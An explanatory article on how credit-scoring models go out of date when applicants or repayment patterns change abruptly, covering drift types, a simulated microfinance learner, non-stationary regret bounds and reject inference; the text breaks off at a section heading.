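# How credit-scoring models detect and recover from abrupt changes in applicants and repayment

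## How a credit-scoring model goes out of date

A credit-scoring model uses what a lender records about a loan applicant to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these models to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and what to charge. Developers fit the model to past loans, so its estimates stay accurate only while new applicants repay as earlier applicants with the same features did. Repayment patterns can change, sometimes overnight. Statisticians call the moment of the change a change point, and the lender usually learns of it late, from loans that have already gone bad.

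### From past loans to a decision

The simplest credit-scoring model is a scorecard. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual for examiners, describes the procedure: the lender assigns points to items on the application, such as length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income, and adds them up. The points often come from logistic regression, which fits the equation

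log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's features and the b's are the weights that best match past outcomes. In *Lessons learned from data stream classification applied to credit scoring*, Barddal, Loezer and colleagues call this method by far the most widely used in the field. All three Brazilian institutions that supplied their data relied on it because staff can inspect each feature's weight separately. Brazilian lenders then rescale the probability to a score between 0 (certain default) and 1,000 (certain repayment).

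Lenders approve or decline applicants by comparing their scores with a cut-off. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, explains in *Comment* that lenders prefer a graded score to a bare yes or no because moving the cut-off lets them control the share of applications they decline and so trade profit against volume. A lender can use expected profit to choose the cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the lender $60 if the borrower repays and costs $940 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit in dollars is 60(1 − p) − 940p, or 60 − 1,000p, which is zero at p = 6%. This lender should approve applicants whose probability of default is below 6% and decline the rest.

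Fitting the weights requires loans whose outcomes the lender already knows. Defaults occur over an extended period after a loan begins, so developers track each loan for a fixed outcome window, which Gayler puts at one year or more. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency within 24 months. Lenders commonly count a borrower as defaulting at three months' arrears, so even someone who never makes a payment is not recorded as a default for months. Developers cannot avoid the wait by using only loans whose outcomes are known early, because that sample would contain far too many defaults. A borrower who stops paying in month five is known to be bad in month eight, but a borrower who keeps paying cannot be classed as good until the window closes.

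Besides waiting out the window, the developer needs time to collect enough applications, cover seasonal variation, prepare the data and install the model. Barddal and colleagues cite development times of 3 to 18 months. Gayler estimates that the oldest loans behind a model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it. Lenders commonly then use the model for three more years, and occasionally for more than five, so some of the evidence behind a decision may be six or eight years old.

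### Three patterns of change

Let x stand for an applicant's features and y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits into

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x),

where P(x) describes who applies and P(y|x) describes how people with given features repay. An applicant-mix shift, also called covariate shift, alters P(x) and leaves P(y|x) alone. A repayment shift, also called concept drift, alters P(y|x).

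A hypothetical lender records only whether each applicant has held the same job for more than two years. These long-employed applicants make up 80% of the total, and 4% of them would default, compared with 12% of the rest. If the lender then advertises on a job-seekers' website and the long-employed fall to 40% of applicants, while the default rate in each group stays the same, the lender faces an applicant-mix shift. It faces a repayment shift if the mix stays the same but a large local employer closes and the default rate among the long-employed doubles to 8%.

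In a third pattern, the overall default rate, P(y), changes while the distribution of features stays the same among defaulters and among repayers. By Bayes' rule, every applicant's odds of default then change by the same factor. If the overall rate rises from 5.6% to 8.8%, the factor is (8.8/91.2) ÷ (5.6/94.4), or about 1.63.

| Pattern | Share long-employed | Default, long-employed | Default, others | Default, all applicants | Expected result per loan to the long-employed |
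|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 4% | 12% | 5.6% | +$20 |
| Applicant-mix shift | 40% | 4% | 12% | 8.8% | +$20 |
| Repayment shift | 80% | 8% | 12% | 8.8% | −$20 |
| Overall-rate change | 79% | 6.3% | 18.2% | 8.8% | −$3 |

All three changes in this invented example produce the same overall default rate, but they call for different responses. After the applicant-mix shift, the model's predictions are still right for every applicant, and the lender approves half as many. After the repayment shift, the lender loses money on each loan it expects to be profitable. After the overall-rate change, the ranking of applicants is still correct, and the lender can repair a logistic regression by adding a constant (here log 1.63, or 0.49) to b₀. In practice, a lender would struggle to draw up even the comparison in the table, because it observes repayment only for the people it approved.

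A shift in the applicant mix is harmless only if the features include everything that predicts default and the model's mathematical form can represent the true relationship. The statistician Hand (2006) sets out these conditions in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* and adds that it would take a brave person to assert both with confidence. When a straight-line model approximates a curved relationship, it fits best where past applicants were most numerous, and a shift in the mix can move new applicants to where it fits worst.

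### What causes the changes

A recession mainly affects repayment. People with unchanged features start to default more often, because default depends partly on events that an application form cannot record. These include later changes in the economy and how the lender handles the account.

Marketing mainly changes the mix of applicants, and Hand ranks changes in marketing and advertising among the most important reasons for shifts in that mix. These shifts are rarely fully separate from changes in how applicants with given features repay. For example, a website for people in urgent need of cash may attract applicants whose forms look ordinary but whose finances are not, which changes the repayment rate among applicants with the same recorded features.

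Competitors also change the pool of applicants. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) models how lenders' screening decisions determine which borrowers remain for other lenders. Applicants whom a low-rate lender rejects move on to one that charges more. Economists call this effect a pool externality (Nordqvist, 2026, *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*). In an earlier draft of the Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat paper, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), each borrower is good or bad, and also more or less "opaque", meaning hard to classify. Lenders differ in precision, and a more precise lender correctly classifies every borrower that a less precise lender classifies correctly. A lender therefore does better after less precise rivals have picked from the pool, and worse after more precise ones have.

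In a hypothetical example, a lender's screening passes 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are good and 100 are bad, so the default rate is 10%. A rival with cruder screening reaches them first. It recognises only 500 of the good applicants, mistakes all 100 bad ones for good, and has the money to lend to half of those it accepts. It takes 250 good and 50 bad borrowers, which leaves the lender with 650 good and 50 bad and lowers its default rate to 7.1%. A more accurate rival might recognise all 900 good applicants and mistake only 20 bad ones for good. If it also lends to half of those it accepts, it takes 450 good and 10 bad borrowers. The lender is left with 450 good and 90 bad, and its default rate rises to 16.7%.

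The model is theoretical and not based on measurements of an actual market, but it is relevant to how the change is classified. Lenders cannot observe opacity, so applicants who look identical on paper default at a different rate than before. A rival's new screening system can therefore cause a shift in repayment even though no borrower has changed behaviour.

Changes in how data are recorded can have the same effect. In an example from the FDIC, some banks do not report customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, so a scoring model may substitute the highest balance ever drawn. A customer who owes $900 on a card with a $5,000 limit uses 18% of it, but if the highest past balance was $1,000, the recorded figure becomes 90% and the score drops. If a large bank changed its reporting policy, the figures for thousands of customers could jump within a month. Gayler, writing from inside the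 industry, describes such jumps as routine, because lenders build their systems to process loans and alter them whenever operations require it. A feature can also become less informative even though its definition stays the same. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, found that language models significantly improve the writing and perceived quality of loan applications on an online credit platform, which makes polished writing weaker evidence of a careful borrower.

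Fraud causes a narrower change. People who learn which answers earn points can submit high-scoring applications without intending to repay, and defaults then jump among the applicants the model rates as safe.

These causes also differ in their timing. A new reporting rule or a plant closure causes an abrupt, lasting change, with one pattern before the change point and another after it. Customers' habits tend to shift gradually, and a lender that refits its model now and then may keep up. A fraud ring that the lender shuts down after three weeks causes an abrupt but brief change, and a model retrained on data from those weeks will be wrong once the fraud stops. In the first weeks, a lasting change and a brief one can look the same in the lender's data if both are abrupt.

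### Population drift in a British bank's loans

Hand calls the changing distribution of customers population drift. The 2006 paper illustrates it with 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The data included 17 features for each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out bad. Hand built a classification rule on data from just before the period and kept its coefficients fixed. Its misclassification rate worsened over the years, which must have been because the customers changed.

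A lender cannot tell from the error rate alone which part of the distribution moved. In the job-tenure example, the errors are approved applicants who default and declined applicants who would have repaid. They make up 20.8% of applicants before any change and 54.4% after the applicant-mix shift, even though every probability the model assigns is still correct.

A second exercise on the same loans compared two kinds of classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, the simpler of the two, forms a single weighted sum of the features. A tree model repeatedly splits customers into smaller groups and can pick up finer patterns. Hand fitted both to every other customer among the first 5,000 and applied them to the alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree started with the lower cost of errors, but its lead faded, noticeably from around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two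 years after the 5,000th customer to know how all 5,000 had fared. By then it was considering roughly its 40,000th applicant, so the tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was disappearing.

Hand argues that the broad features of a population, which a simple model captures, tend to outlast the fine ones. Gayler agrees from professional experience, without adding data, and suggests fitting a linear model first, then using a tree to predict only what the linear model leaves unexplained. The part that decays fastest then contributes little to the prediction. This evidence comes from a gradual decline at one bank. A simple model deteriorates more gradually, but it still has to be replaced when the pattern it captured has gone.

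Hand and Gayler differ on how often lenders replace their models. Hand writes that banks update their rules every few months, while Gayler reports that models are used for years. Barddal and colleagues likewise find that it is not rare for institutions to keep a model unchanged for years. The outcome window limits even the most diligent lenders, because a model refitted today on fully observed loans includes no data on the past year's borrowers.

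### Noise against staleness

Once a lender has repayment outcomes from after a change, it must decide how much weight to give the older ones. Including older loans makes estimates vary less by chance, because they are based on more data, but those loans may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

The lender might have 10,000 old loans to the long-employed applicants described earlier, with a 4% default rate. If the true rate has since doubled to 8%, the old figure is four percentage points too low, and fewer than 50 new loans are enough to give an estimate that is, on average, as accurate as one that pools all the loans. If the rate has risen only to 5%, it takes about 500 new loans before they give a more accurate estimate on their own. If the rate has not changed, discarding the old loans only makes the estimate less accurate. The typical error of an estimate from 500 loans is then more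 than four times that of an estimate from all the loans.

A pooled batch model, which the lender refits from time to time on all stored loans with equal weight, tends to be out of date. After the doubling to 8%, its estimate for this group passes the 6% cut-off only once the data contain as many new loans as old ones. The lender would make 10,000 more loans before then, at an expected loss of $20 each, or $200,000 in total. Loans granted while waiting for outcomes would add to that loss.

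An online learner, which adjusts its parameters whenever new outcomes arrive, can be made to react much faster, but it will then also react to random variation. Suppose it effectively relies on the latest 100 loans. If the true default rate is still 4%, the observed rate will exceed 6% by chance about 11% of the time, and the lender will then turn away a profitable group of customers.

A lender that knew when the change happened could delete the loans from before that date and keep the rest. If it doesn't know the date, it can apply a forgetting factor, which steadily reduces the weight of old loans whether or not anything has changed, or it can run a statistical test and discard old loans only when the test detects a change.

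## A simulated microfinance lender whose applicants change without notice

Microfinance institutions make small loans to people whom banks rarely serve, often in places with no repayment records from which to build a scorecard. In *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance*, Kurniawan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) designed an online learner for such lenders that adjusts its approval rule after every batch of outcomes, without first estimating anyone's probability of default. In one simulation, they replaced the applicants with a different population partway through and gave the learner no signal of the change. Unlike a working lender, the designers of a simulation know when the change happened and which decisions were right before and after it.

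### How the policy decides and learns

The simulated lender receives 10 applications in each of 500 lending periods. An artificial applicant has 100 features, most of them numbers between 0 and 4, and some may be missing. For each application the lender computes

q = (1/n) Σⱼ (φⱼsⱼ + εⱼ),

where n is the number of features, sⱼ is the applicant's value on feature j, and the sum covers only the features that the applicant supplied. The weight φⱼ sets how much the feature matters. The constant εⱼ counts only when feature j is present, so the learner can treat a blank differently from a zero. The lender then approves the application with probability

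L(q) = 2exp(q) / (1 + exp(q)) − 1,

which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 46% at q = 1 and 91% at q = 3. Low-scoring applicants therefore still receive an occasional loan, which brings in information about them and costs the lender some defaults.

A loan of one unit earns the lender r if the borrower repays and −1 if the borrower defaults. A rejection earns 0. Some applications come from groups whose members are liable for one another's debts, and there the reward grows in proportion to the size of the group. The authors set r at 0.35. Approving someone who repays with probability p then earns, on average,

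0.35p − (1 − p) = 1.35p − 1,

which is positive only if p exceeds 1/1.35, or about 74%. This lender can profit from applicants with a 25% chance of default, while the lender that stood to gain $60 or lose $940 had to stop at 6%. The rule assumes that a default wipes out the whole loan and that lending has no other costs. A donor's subsidy of e per unit lent would lower the threshold to (1 − e)/1.35, so a subsidy of 0.10 would bring it down to 67%.

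Once the outcomes are in, the learner compares each application's reward Rᵢ with R̄, the average reward over all earlier periods. For each weight k it computes

Fₖ = the average of wᵢₖ(Rᵢ − R̄) over the period's applications.

The factor wᵢₖ is the proportional change that a slight rise in weight k causes in the probability of the decision the lender made on application i. The learner adds αₜFₖ to the weight, where αₜ is the step size, and moves the result back into the permitted range if it falls outside. This update makes decisions that earned more than the average more likely for similar applicants, and those that earned less than the average less likely.

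Suppose there is only one feature, the applicant's value for it is 1, the approval probability is 50% and the average reward so far is 0.05. A repaid loan contributes +0.225 to F for that feature's weight, and a default contributes −0.788. A rejection contributes +0.038, because it earned less than the average. These contributions cancel out over many applicants when the repayment probability is 74.1%, the break-even rate. The learner therefore raises the chance of approval for people above that rate and lowers it for people below. Replacing the average of 0.05 with another number changes each contribution but not the break-even rate.

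The step size in period t is αₜ = D/(G√t), where D is an upper limit on the distance between any two permitted settings of the weights and G is a limit on the typical size of F. Steps start large, so the learner adjusts quickly while it has little data, and then shrink so that the weights settle. Of 14 values of D/G tested on one unchanging population, 10 gave the best results. The step size is then 10 in the first period, 0.82 in period 150 and 0.45 in period 500. The learner settled on a poor policy with much smaller steps and overshot with much larger ones.

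During the first 50 periods, the method also searched more widely by running ten settings of the weights at once, keeping the five best and drawing five new ones at random each time. After period 50, it kept only the best setting and relied on the gradual updates.

### A population with the opposite weights

In the change experiment, the applicant population switched at period 150, after 1,500 applications. The two artificial populations were chosen to have a similar spread of repayment probabilities but opposite feature weights, so features that had pointed to repayment now pointed to default. A real lender might face a similar reversal if it had learned that families with more cattle repay more reliably, and then a cattle disease ruined the largest owners. In the simulation, the default rate would hardly move among all applicants but would jump among those the lender approved, because the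 old weights now select the wrong people.

The learner was compared with more conventional pooled batch models, which were refitted at the end of every period on all the data so far. One was a credit-score method that fits a bell-shaped curve to the average of an applicant's features. This method had a generous advantage, because after each period it received the true repayment probabilities instead of just the outcomes. The others were logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates repayers from defaulters) and a method that the paper calls a random forest.

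The online policy recovered faster than the others, but Kurniawan and colleagues show this only as a plotted curve of average reward, without a recovery time or total loss. *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (Deng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2023), the published version, includes the same test and also gives no recovery time. It reports that the "random forest" performs about as well as the online policy when applicants do not change, so the case for choosing the online policy over the random forest depends heavily on the change experiment.

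Simple arithmetic explains why the pooled models were slow. After k periods of new data, the new data make up k/(150 + k) of the total. If a linear model should give a feature a weight of +1 before the switch and −1 after it, and the two sets of data are otherwise alike, a pooled least-squares fit gives it a weight of

(150 − k) / (150 + k).

| End of period | New data as share of all data | Weight when pooling all data | Weight when using the last 50 periods |
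|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0% | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 160 | 6% | +0.88 | +0.60 |
| 175 | 14% | +0.71 | 0 |
| 200 | 25% | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| 300 | 50% | 0 | −1.00 |
| 500 | 70% | −0.40 | −1.00 |

The pooled fit keeps the wrong sign until period 300, so for 150 periods it ranks the worst applicants highest. After that it ranks them correctly but understates the differences between them. At the end of the simulation the weight is 40% of what it should be, and a lender with a cut-off at 74% would still misjudge many applicants near the cut-off. These figures assume that the lender sees every outcome. A lender that sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves could take longer to recover.

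### Did the pooled models get a fair test?

The last column of the table shows a remedy that none of the competing methods used. A lender that refits its model every period can easily drop old loans too, and with a window of 50 periods the sign changes after period 175. However, by period 500 the window holds only 500 applications, compared with 5,000 in the pooled data, so its estimates have a typical random error about three times as large. A forgetting factor would also have sped up the recovery. The experiment therefore shows only that a method favouring recent data beats methods that weight all data equally, not that online learning beats refitting.

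A complete reversal is also the worst kind of change for pooling, and few of the changes that lenders meet reverse every predictor at once. If the correct weight had fallen only from 1 to 0.5, the pooled fit would have given a weight of 0.88 in period 200. That is too high, but the lender would still have ranked applicants in the right order.

The choice of software weakened two of the paper's comparisons. Its "random forest" was fitted with MATLAB's `fitctree`, which grows a single decision tree. A real random forest averages many trees, which makes its predictions less noisy, though one trained on the pooled data would still have mixed the two populations. For logistic regression, some settings were tuned and the rest were left at their defaults, under which the software approves anyone it rates more likely than not to repay. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would be approved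 but costs this lender 0.19 per unit lent. Logistic regression produces a probability, so the cut-off could have been set at 74%, but the paper blames the method, claiming that it cannot serve a lender's chosen objective.

Every method in the simulation benefited from fast outcomes, because borrowers repay or default in the same period they borrow and the lender knows the results before it next decides. With a 12-month outcome window, the lender would apply its old rule to about a year's worth of new applicants before learning the first of their outcomes.

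Group lending also made it unusually easy to learn which features matter. The simulation drew group sizes evenly from 1 to 100 and gave each member a random sum of money at the end of the period, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A group defaults if its members hold an average of less than 1.35. When the expected sum is 1.45 per member, a single borrower repays 58% of the time and a group of 100 repays 98% of the time. When it is 1.25, the figures are 42% and about 2%. Ten large groups therefore reveal much more than ten individuals would, so a lender to individuals should expect any learner to recover more slowly.

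Two features of the online learner hindered it after the population changed. By period 150 its steps had shrunk to 8% of their original size, whatever the values of D and G, and they kept shrinking after the switch. Its average reward R̄ was also out of date, since in period 201 three-quarters of the periods in it still came from the old population. An outdated average makes the updates noisier but doesn't push them in the wrong direction, because R̄ cancels out of the expected update, as in the one-feature example.

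### Why the convergence theorem does not cover the switch

Kurniawan and colleagues prove a theorem about how quickly their policy improves. Let V(z) be the expected reward per period with weights z, and let z* be the best setting. With the step size D/(G√t), over T periods,

E[(1/T) Σₜ (V(z*) − V(zₜ))] ≤ 3DG / (2√T).

The upper limit on the learner's average shortfall from the best policy thus halves whenever the number of periods quadruples. The proof assumes that V never changes. After the switch, a new V reaches its maximum at a different point, so no single z* is best in every period.

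Defining z* as the best fixed policy over the whole run would not help the lender much. Suppose the right policy for each population earns 0.10 per application and the reversed policy loses 0.20. Over 150 periods of each population, a lender that kept either policy throughout would lose 0.05 per application on average, so rejecting everyone and earning nothing would be better. A learner that earned nothing would match that benchmark, even though using the right policy for each population would have earned 0.10 per application.

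The proof has a gap even when the population never changes. It needs V to be concave (its graph never curves upward), because otherwise small uphill steps may end on a minor peak. The proof bases this on the concave shape of L. But each applicant's contribution to V is L(q) multiplied by the expected reward from approval, which is negative for anyone below the 74% break-even rate. Multiplying a concave function by a negative number makes it convex, so V need not be concave when the population includes both good and bad applicants.

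Where V is concave, one can begin the authors' argument at the change point instead of at period 1. If the new population arrives in period r, the total expected shortfall from its best policy by period s is at most

DG(1.5√s − √(r − 1)).

The longer this policy has run undisturbed, the weaker its guarantee after a change, because the learner's steps get smaller over time. The limit over the 150 periods after a switch is 13.7DG if the switch comes after 150 periods and 62DG if it comes after 15,000.

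### Guarantees for a population that changes

Researchers call the gap between a learner's total reward and that of a benchmark its regret. Static regret uses the best single policy in hindsight as the benchmark. Switching regret uses the best sequence of policies with a limited number of switches. Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to change policy in every round:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ (f*ₜ − Rₜ),

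where f*ₜ is the expected reward of the best policy for round t and Rₜ is the learner's reward. In the example above, a learner that earns nothing on 3,000 applications has a static regret of zero. Its switching regret, with one switch allowed, is 300 loan units, and so is its dynamic regret.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced fixed-share, an early method with a switching guarantee. It combines the predictions of n fixed rules, or "experts", and gives more weight to rules that have done well. In the usual version of such a scheme, a rule's weight falls exponentially with its past losses, so a rule that performs badly for a long time ends up with almost no weight. Fixed-share moves a little weight back to the other rules in every round, so a rule with little weight can recover quickly.

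A small example shows the difference this makes. Suppose there are two rules, and the first loses 0.1 less than the second in each of 150 rounds, after which their positions reverse. If each weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−loss) per round, the second rule needs 150 rounds to draw level, just as the pooled fit did. If each rule also passes 1% of its weight to the other every round, the second rule overtakes in 18. For losses between 0 and 1 per round, Herbster and Warmuth also give a variant, called variable share, whose extra loss compared with the best sequence of rules does not depend on the number of rounds. That extra loss is

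O(k log n + k log(B/k)),

where k is the number of switches and B is the total loss of that best sequence. The O means "up to a constant factor". Roughly, each switch adds a cost for finding the new best rule and a cost for not knowing when the switch occurred. More candidate rules add little, since n enters only through its logarithm.

A lender can also run several copies of a learner with different memory lengths. Follow-the-Leading-History, the method in Hazan and Seshadhri's *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (2007), starts a new copy in every round and weights the copies by their recent performance. A copy that starts just after a change has learned nothing from the old data, and it gains weight as the older copies perform worse. For the microfinance lender, a copy started in period 151 would take full-sized steps and average its reward over new applicants only.

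Hazan and Seshadhri motivate the method with a driver who chooses a route every day. One route is fastest for the first half of the period and another for the second half. Standard algorithms learn the first route and then drift towards an even split between the two, which gives low static regret but poor results after the change. The authors therefore use adaptive regret, the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. If the underlying learner has a static regret of R(T) over T rounds, and losses are convex and lie between 0 and M, their method's adaptive regret is at most

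R(T) + O(M√(T log T)).

Running a copy from every starting date soon takes a lot of computation. A faster version keeps only about log T copies, but this multiplies the regret by roughly log T. The remaining copies are spaced so that, for any past date, at least one started between that date and the halfway point to the present. In period 200, for example, at least one remaining copy started between periods 150 and 175. Hazan and Seshadhri also note that plain gradient descent, the method behind the microfinance updates, has good adaptive regret in some settings, such as when losses are linear.

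These guarantees require the lender to know, after each round, how every copy's decisions would have turned out. But a lender cannot see whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Researchers study this limited feedback in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. An option that looked bad earlier may have improved, and the learner can find out only by trying it again.

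One solution is to restart the learner when a test detects a change. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) added a simple change detector to a standard bandit algorithm. The resulting algorithm's regret is O(√(SKT log T)) for K options and S stable stretches over T rounds. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) gave the first optimal bound for an algorithm that doesn't have to be tuned to the number of changes. The algorithm, AdSwitch, settles on the option that seems best, occasionally tries the discarded ones and starts again if it detects a change. Its regret grows as √(ST), ignoring the number of options and logarithmic factors.

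Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, combine restarts with several memory lengths. Their method, MASTER, takes almost any learner that works in a stable environment and schedules copies of it to run for 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. The copy with the shortest scheduled run makes the decision, because short runs can reveal large changes quickly while longer ones can pick up smaller changes. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns much more than the earlier estimates had allowed for, a sign that a neglected option has improved. It also restarts if rewards fall far short of the forecasts. In most of the settings they study, its dynamic regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

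min{√(ST), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T},

where Δ is the total amount of change, added up over all rounds. The method does not need to know S or Δ in advance. Beyond the simpler bandit problems, earlier methods with a fixed window, a fixed forgetting factor or restarts at fixed intervals achieved S^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when their designers knew S. For the microfinance simulation's 5,000 decisions and two populations, the leading terms are 100 for √(ST) and 368 for S^(1/3)T^(2/3).

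The omitted constants and logarithms matter far more than this difference. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked them out for MASTER. For 5,000 decisions, their formula puts MASTER's guaranteed limit on regret at 25 million or more, although regret cannot exceed 5,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit is useful only for runs of more than 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. They also proved that MASTER's two tests can never trigger a restart in runs of fewer than about 1.24 billion rounds. The British bank in Hand's study would need more than 60,000 years to make that many loans at the rate it was lending.

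A lender also has no reason to restart learning after every change it can detect. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) counts only severe changes, in which a different option becomes best and the accumulated difference in reward is large. Its procedure achieves lower regret when few changes are severe, again without knowing how many there will be. If repayment in some group of microfinance applicants fell from 95% to 85%, the lender would earn less but should still approve them, because 85% is above the break-even rate. If repayment fell from 80% to 65%, which is below that rate, the lender should stop approving them.

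In simulated bandit problems with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues compared MASTER with learners that restart at random times and with learners that restart when a statistical test detects a change. The test-based learners consistently performed best.

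## Lending to some rejected applicants in order to notice a change

A statistical test can detect a change only in outcomes that the lender sees, and the lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved, who may be a minority. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, these records contain 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 rejections, so 86% of those applications have no repayment outcome.

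Some changes are much harder to notice than others because a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves. Its losses rise if approved borrowers begin to repay less often, but its records won't show it if rejected applicants become more likely to repay.

### Why retraining repeats the refusal

Suppose a lender stopped lending to self-employed applicants years ago, when 60% of them repaid, and that 85% would repay now. A pooled batch model refitted this month still gives the old estimate, because it has only the old loans to learn from. A forgetting factor gives those loans less weight, but no new ones replace them, so the estimate for the self-employed then depends on how other people repaid. Application forms don't reveal the change either if the applicants look the same as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews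 research that found that methods without outcomes can detect a change in applicants' features but not a change in repayment alone.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender caught in this loop. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the lender's starting data included nobody from that group who had repaid. The lender refitted its model in each of 12 periods. In one typical setting, it never approved anyone from the group, while a lender with representative starting data approved 59% of the group's applicants.

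The lender's own loans made the model look more accurate than it was. Chien and colleagues measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, at 0.795 on those loans and 0.671 on an unbiased sample of applicants. When the lender approved a random 1% of the people it would have refused, the AUC on the unbiased sample rose to 0.738, almost two-thirds of the way to the 0.777 achieved by starting with representative data.

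### Loans that Monedo made without scoring

Few researchers can check how rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could do so in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, a financial technology company, had granted 1,967 microloans in Spain at random, without scoring the applicants. The rest of the data covers 39,579 applications that Monedo approved after scoring and 18,047 that it rejected, with 2,409 features for each. The bad rate, meaning the share of borrowers who were delinquent for at least three consecutive months, was 39% among applicants approved by score and 66% among those approved at random.

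The file evidently leaves out many rejected applicants. If Monedo had approved 39,579 of every 57,626 scored applicants, the overall bad rate could not have exceeded 58%, even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, yet the random sample's bad rate was 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues put the company's historical approval rate at 20–40%. At those rates, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, if the random sample came from the same population. The data run from 2013 to 2019, and the paper does not date the random approvals separately, so a change over time could explain part of the gap between the 39% bad rate among approved applicants and the 66% in the random sample.

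With so many defaults, random approval is expensive. For their profit estimates, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, it would have lost about $80 on each of the 1,967 loans, or about $158,000 in total.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Most lenders have no such sample, and some use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a cautious version called bias-aware self-learning. As tuned for Monedo, it first drops the 1% of rejected applicants who least resemble approved ones. It then draws a random 30% of the rest and scores them with a logistic regression fitted to approved borrowers. It labels the safest 1% of this draw "good" and the riskiest 2% "bad". The lender adds both groups to the training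 data and refits its main model, which combines many small decision trees. The cycle repeats until performance stops improving, up to a maximum of five rounds. With 18,047 rejections, the first round would label about 54 people good and 107 bad.

On the randomly approved applicants, this lowered the average bad rate among those the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%, at approval rates of 20–40%. The AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.817. A simple alternative, labelling every rejected applicant as bad, raised the bad rate to 31.4%.

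Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting the lender's estimate of a model's performance than from self-learning. They assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the probability implied by an earlier score, and measured performance on approved and rejected applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. Using these better estimates to choose the approval rate raised profit by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 cents for self-learning. They also report a gain of $29.27 on the average $375 loan, but that would be 7.8 cents per dollar, which exceeds their reported maximum of 5.67 cents.

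None of these experiments tests a change over time. In the simulations, applicants come from the same distribution in all 500 batches. The tests on Monedo's loans use random resampling and do not train on earlier loans to predict later ones. Both methods would miss an improvement among rejected applicants, because they infer whether those applicants would repay from approved borrowers and old scores. If repayment among the rejected rose from 60% to 85%, those inputs would stay the same, and the methods would again label the applicants with the worst scores as defaulters in the training data.

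*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic problem. It uses data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults, and argues that such data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. Very different assumptions about the 5,780 rejected applicants can fit the bank's records equally well.

### Approving on an optimistic assumption

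A lender can instead learn about applicants it would normally reject by sometimes lending to them. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) treats lending as a sequence of decisions. The lender gains 1 if a loan is repaid and loses 1 if the borrower defaults. If it rejects an applicant, it gains nothing and doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. Approving an applicant has a positive expected profit if they are more likely than not to repay.

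The PLOT algorithm fits a neural network to the loans made so far and uses it to score a new batch of applicants. It picks at random some of the applicants the network would reject and adds them to the data as if they had repaid. It then trains a second network on the enlarged data and approves whoever that network predicts will repay. Afterwards it keeps only true outcomes in the data, so if the second network was too optimistic, the resulting defaults correct later predictions.

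This is more likely to lead to a trial loan when the lender has made few loans to similar applicants. Suppose, for simplicity, that the estimate for a group is its past repayment rate. If the lender has made the group one loan, which defaulted, a single pretended repayment raises the estimate from 0% to 50%, and the next applicant gets a loan. If it has made 1,000 loans and 400 were repaid, the estimate rises only from 40% to 40.1%, and the lender keeps refusing the group even if its members have since become much more likely to repay.

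PLOT is therefore better suited to unfamiliar kinds of applicants than to familiar kinds whose repayment has changed. Pacchiano and colleagues let the applicant mix vary but assume that people with given features always repay at the same rate and that outcomes arrive immediately. They caution that their guarantees and experiments rely on data from an unchanging distribution. The algorithm matched or beat its competitors on three public data sets, and was three to five times as likely to overturn a wrong rejection as a correct one. However, none of these data sets contains loan repayments. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a bank's marketing succeeds and whether a handwritten digit is a 5.

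### Twenty random approvals a month

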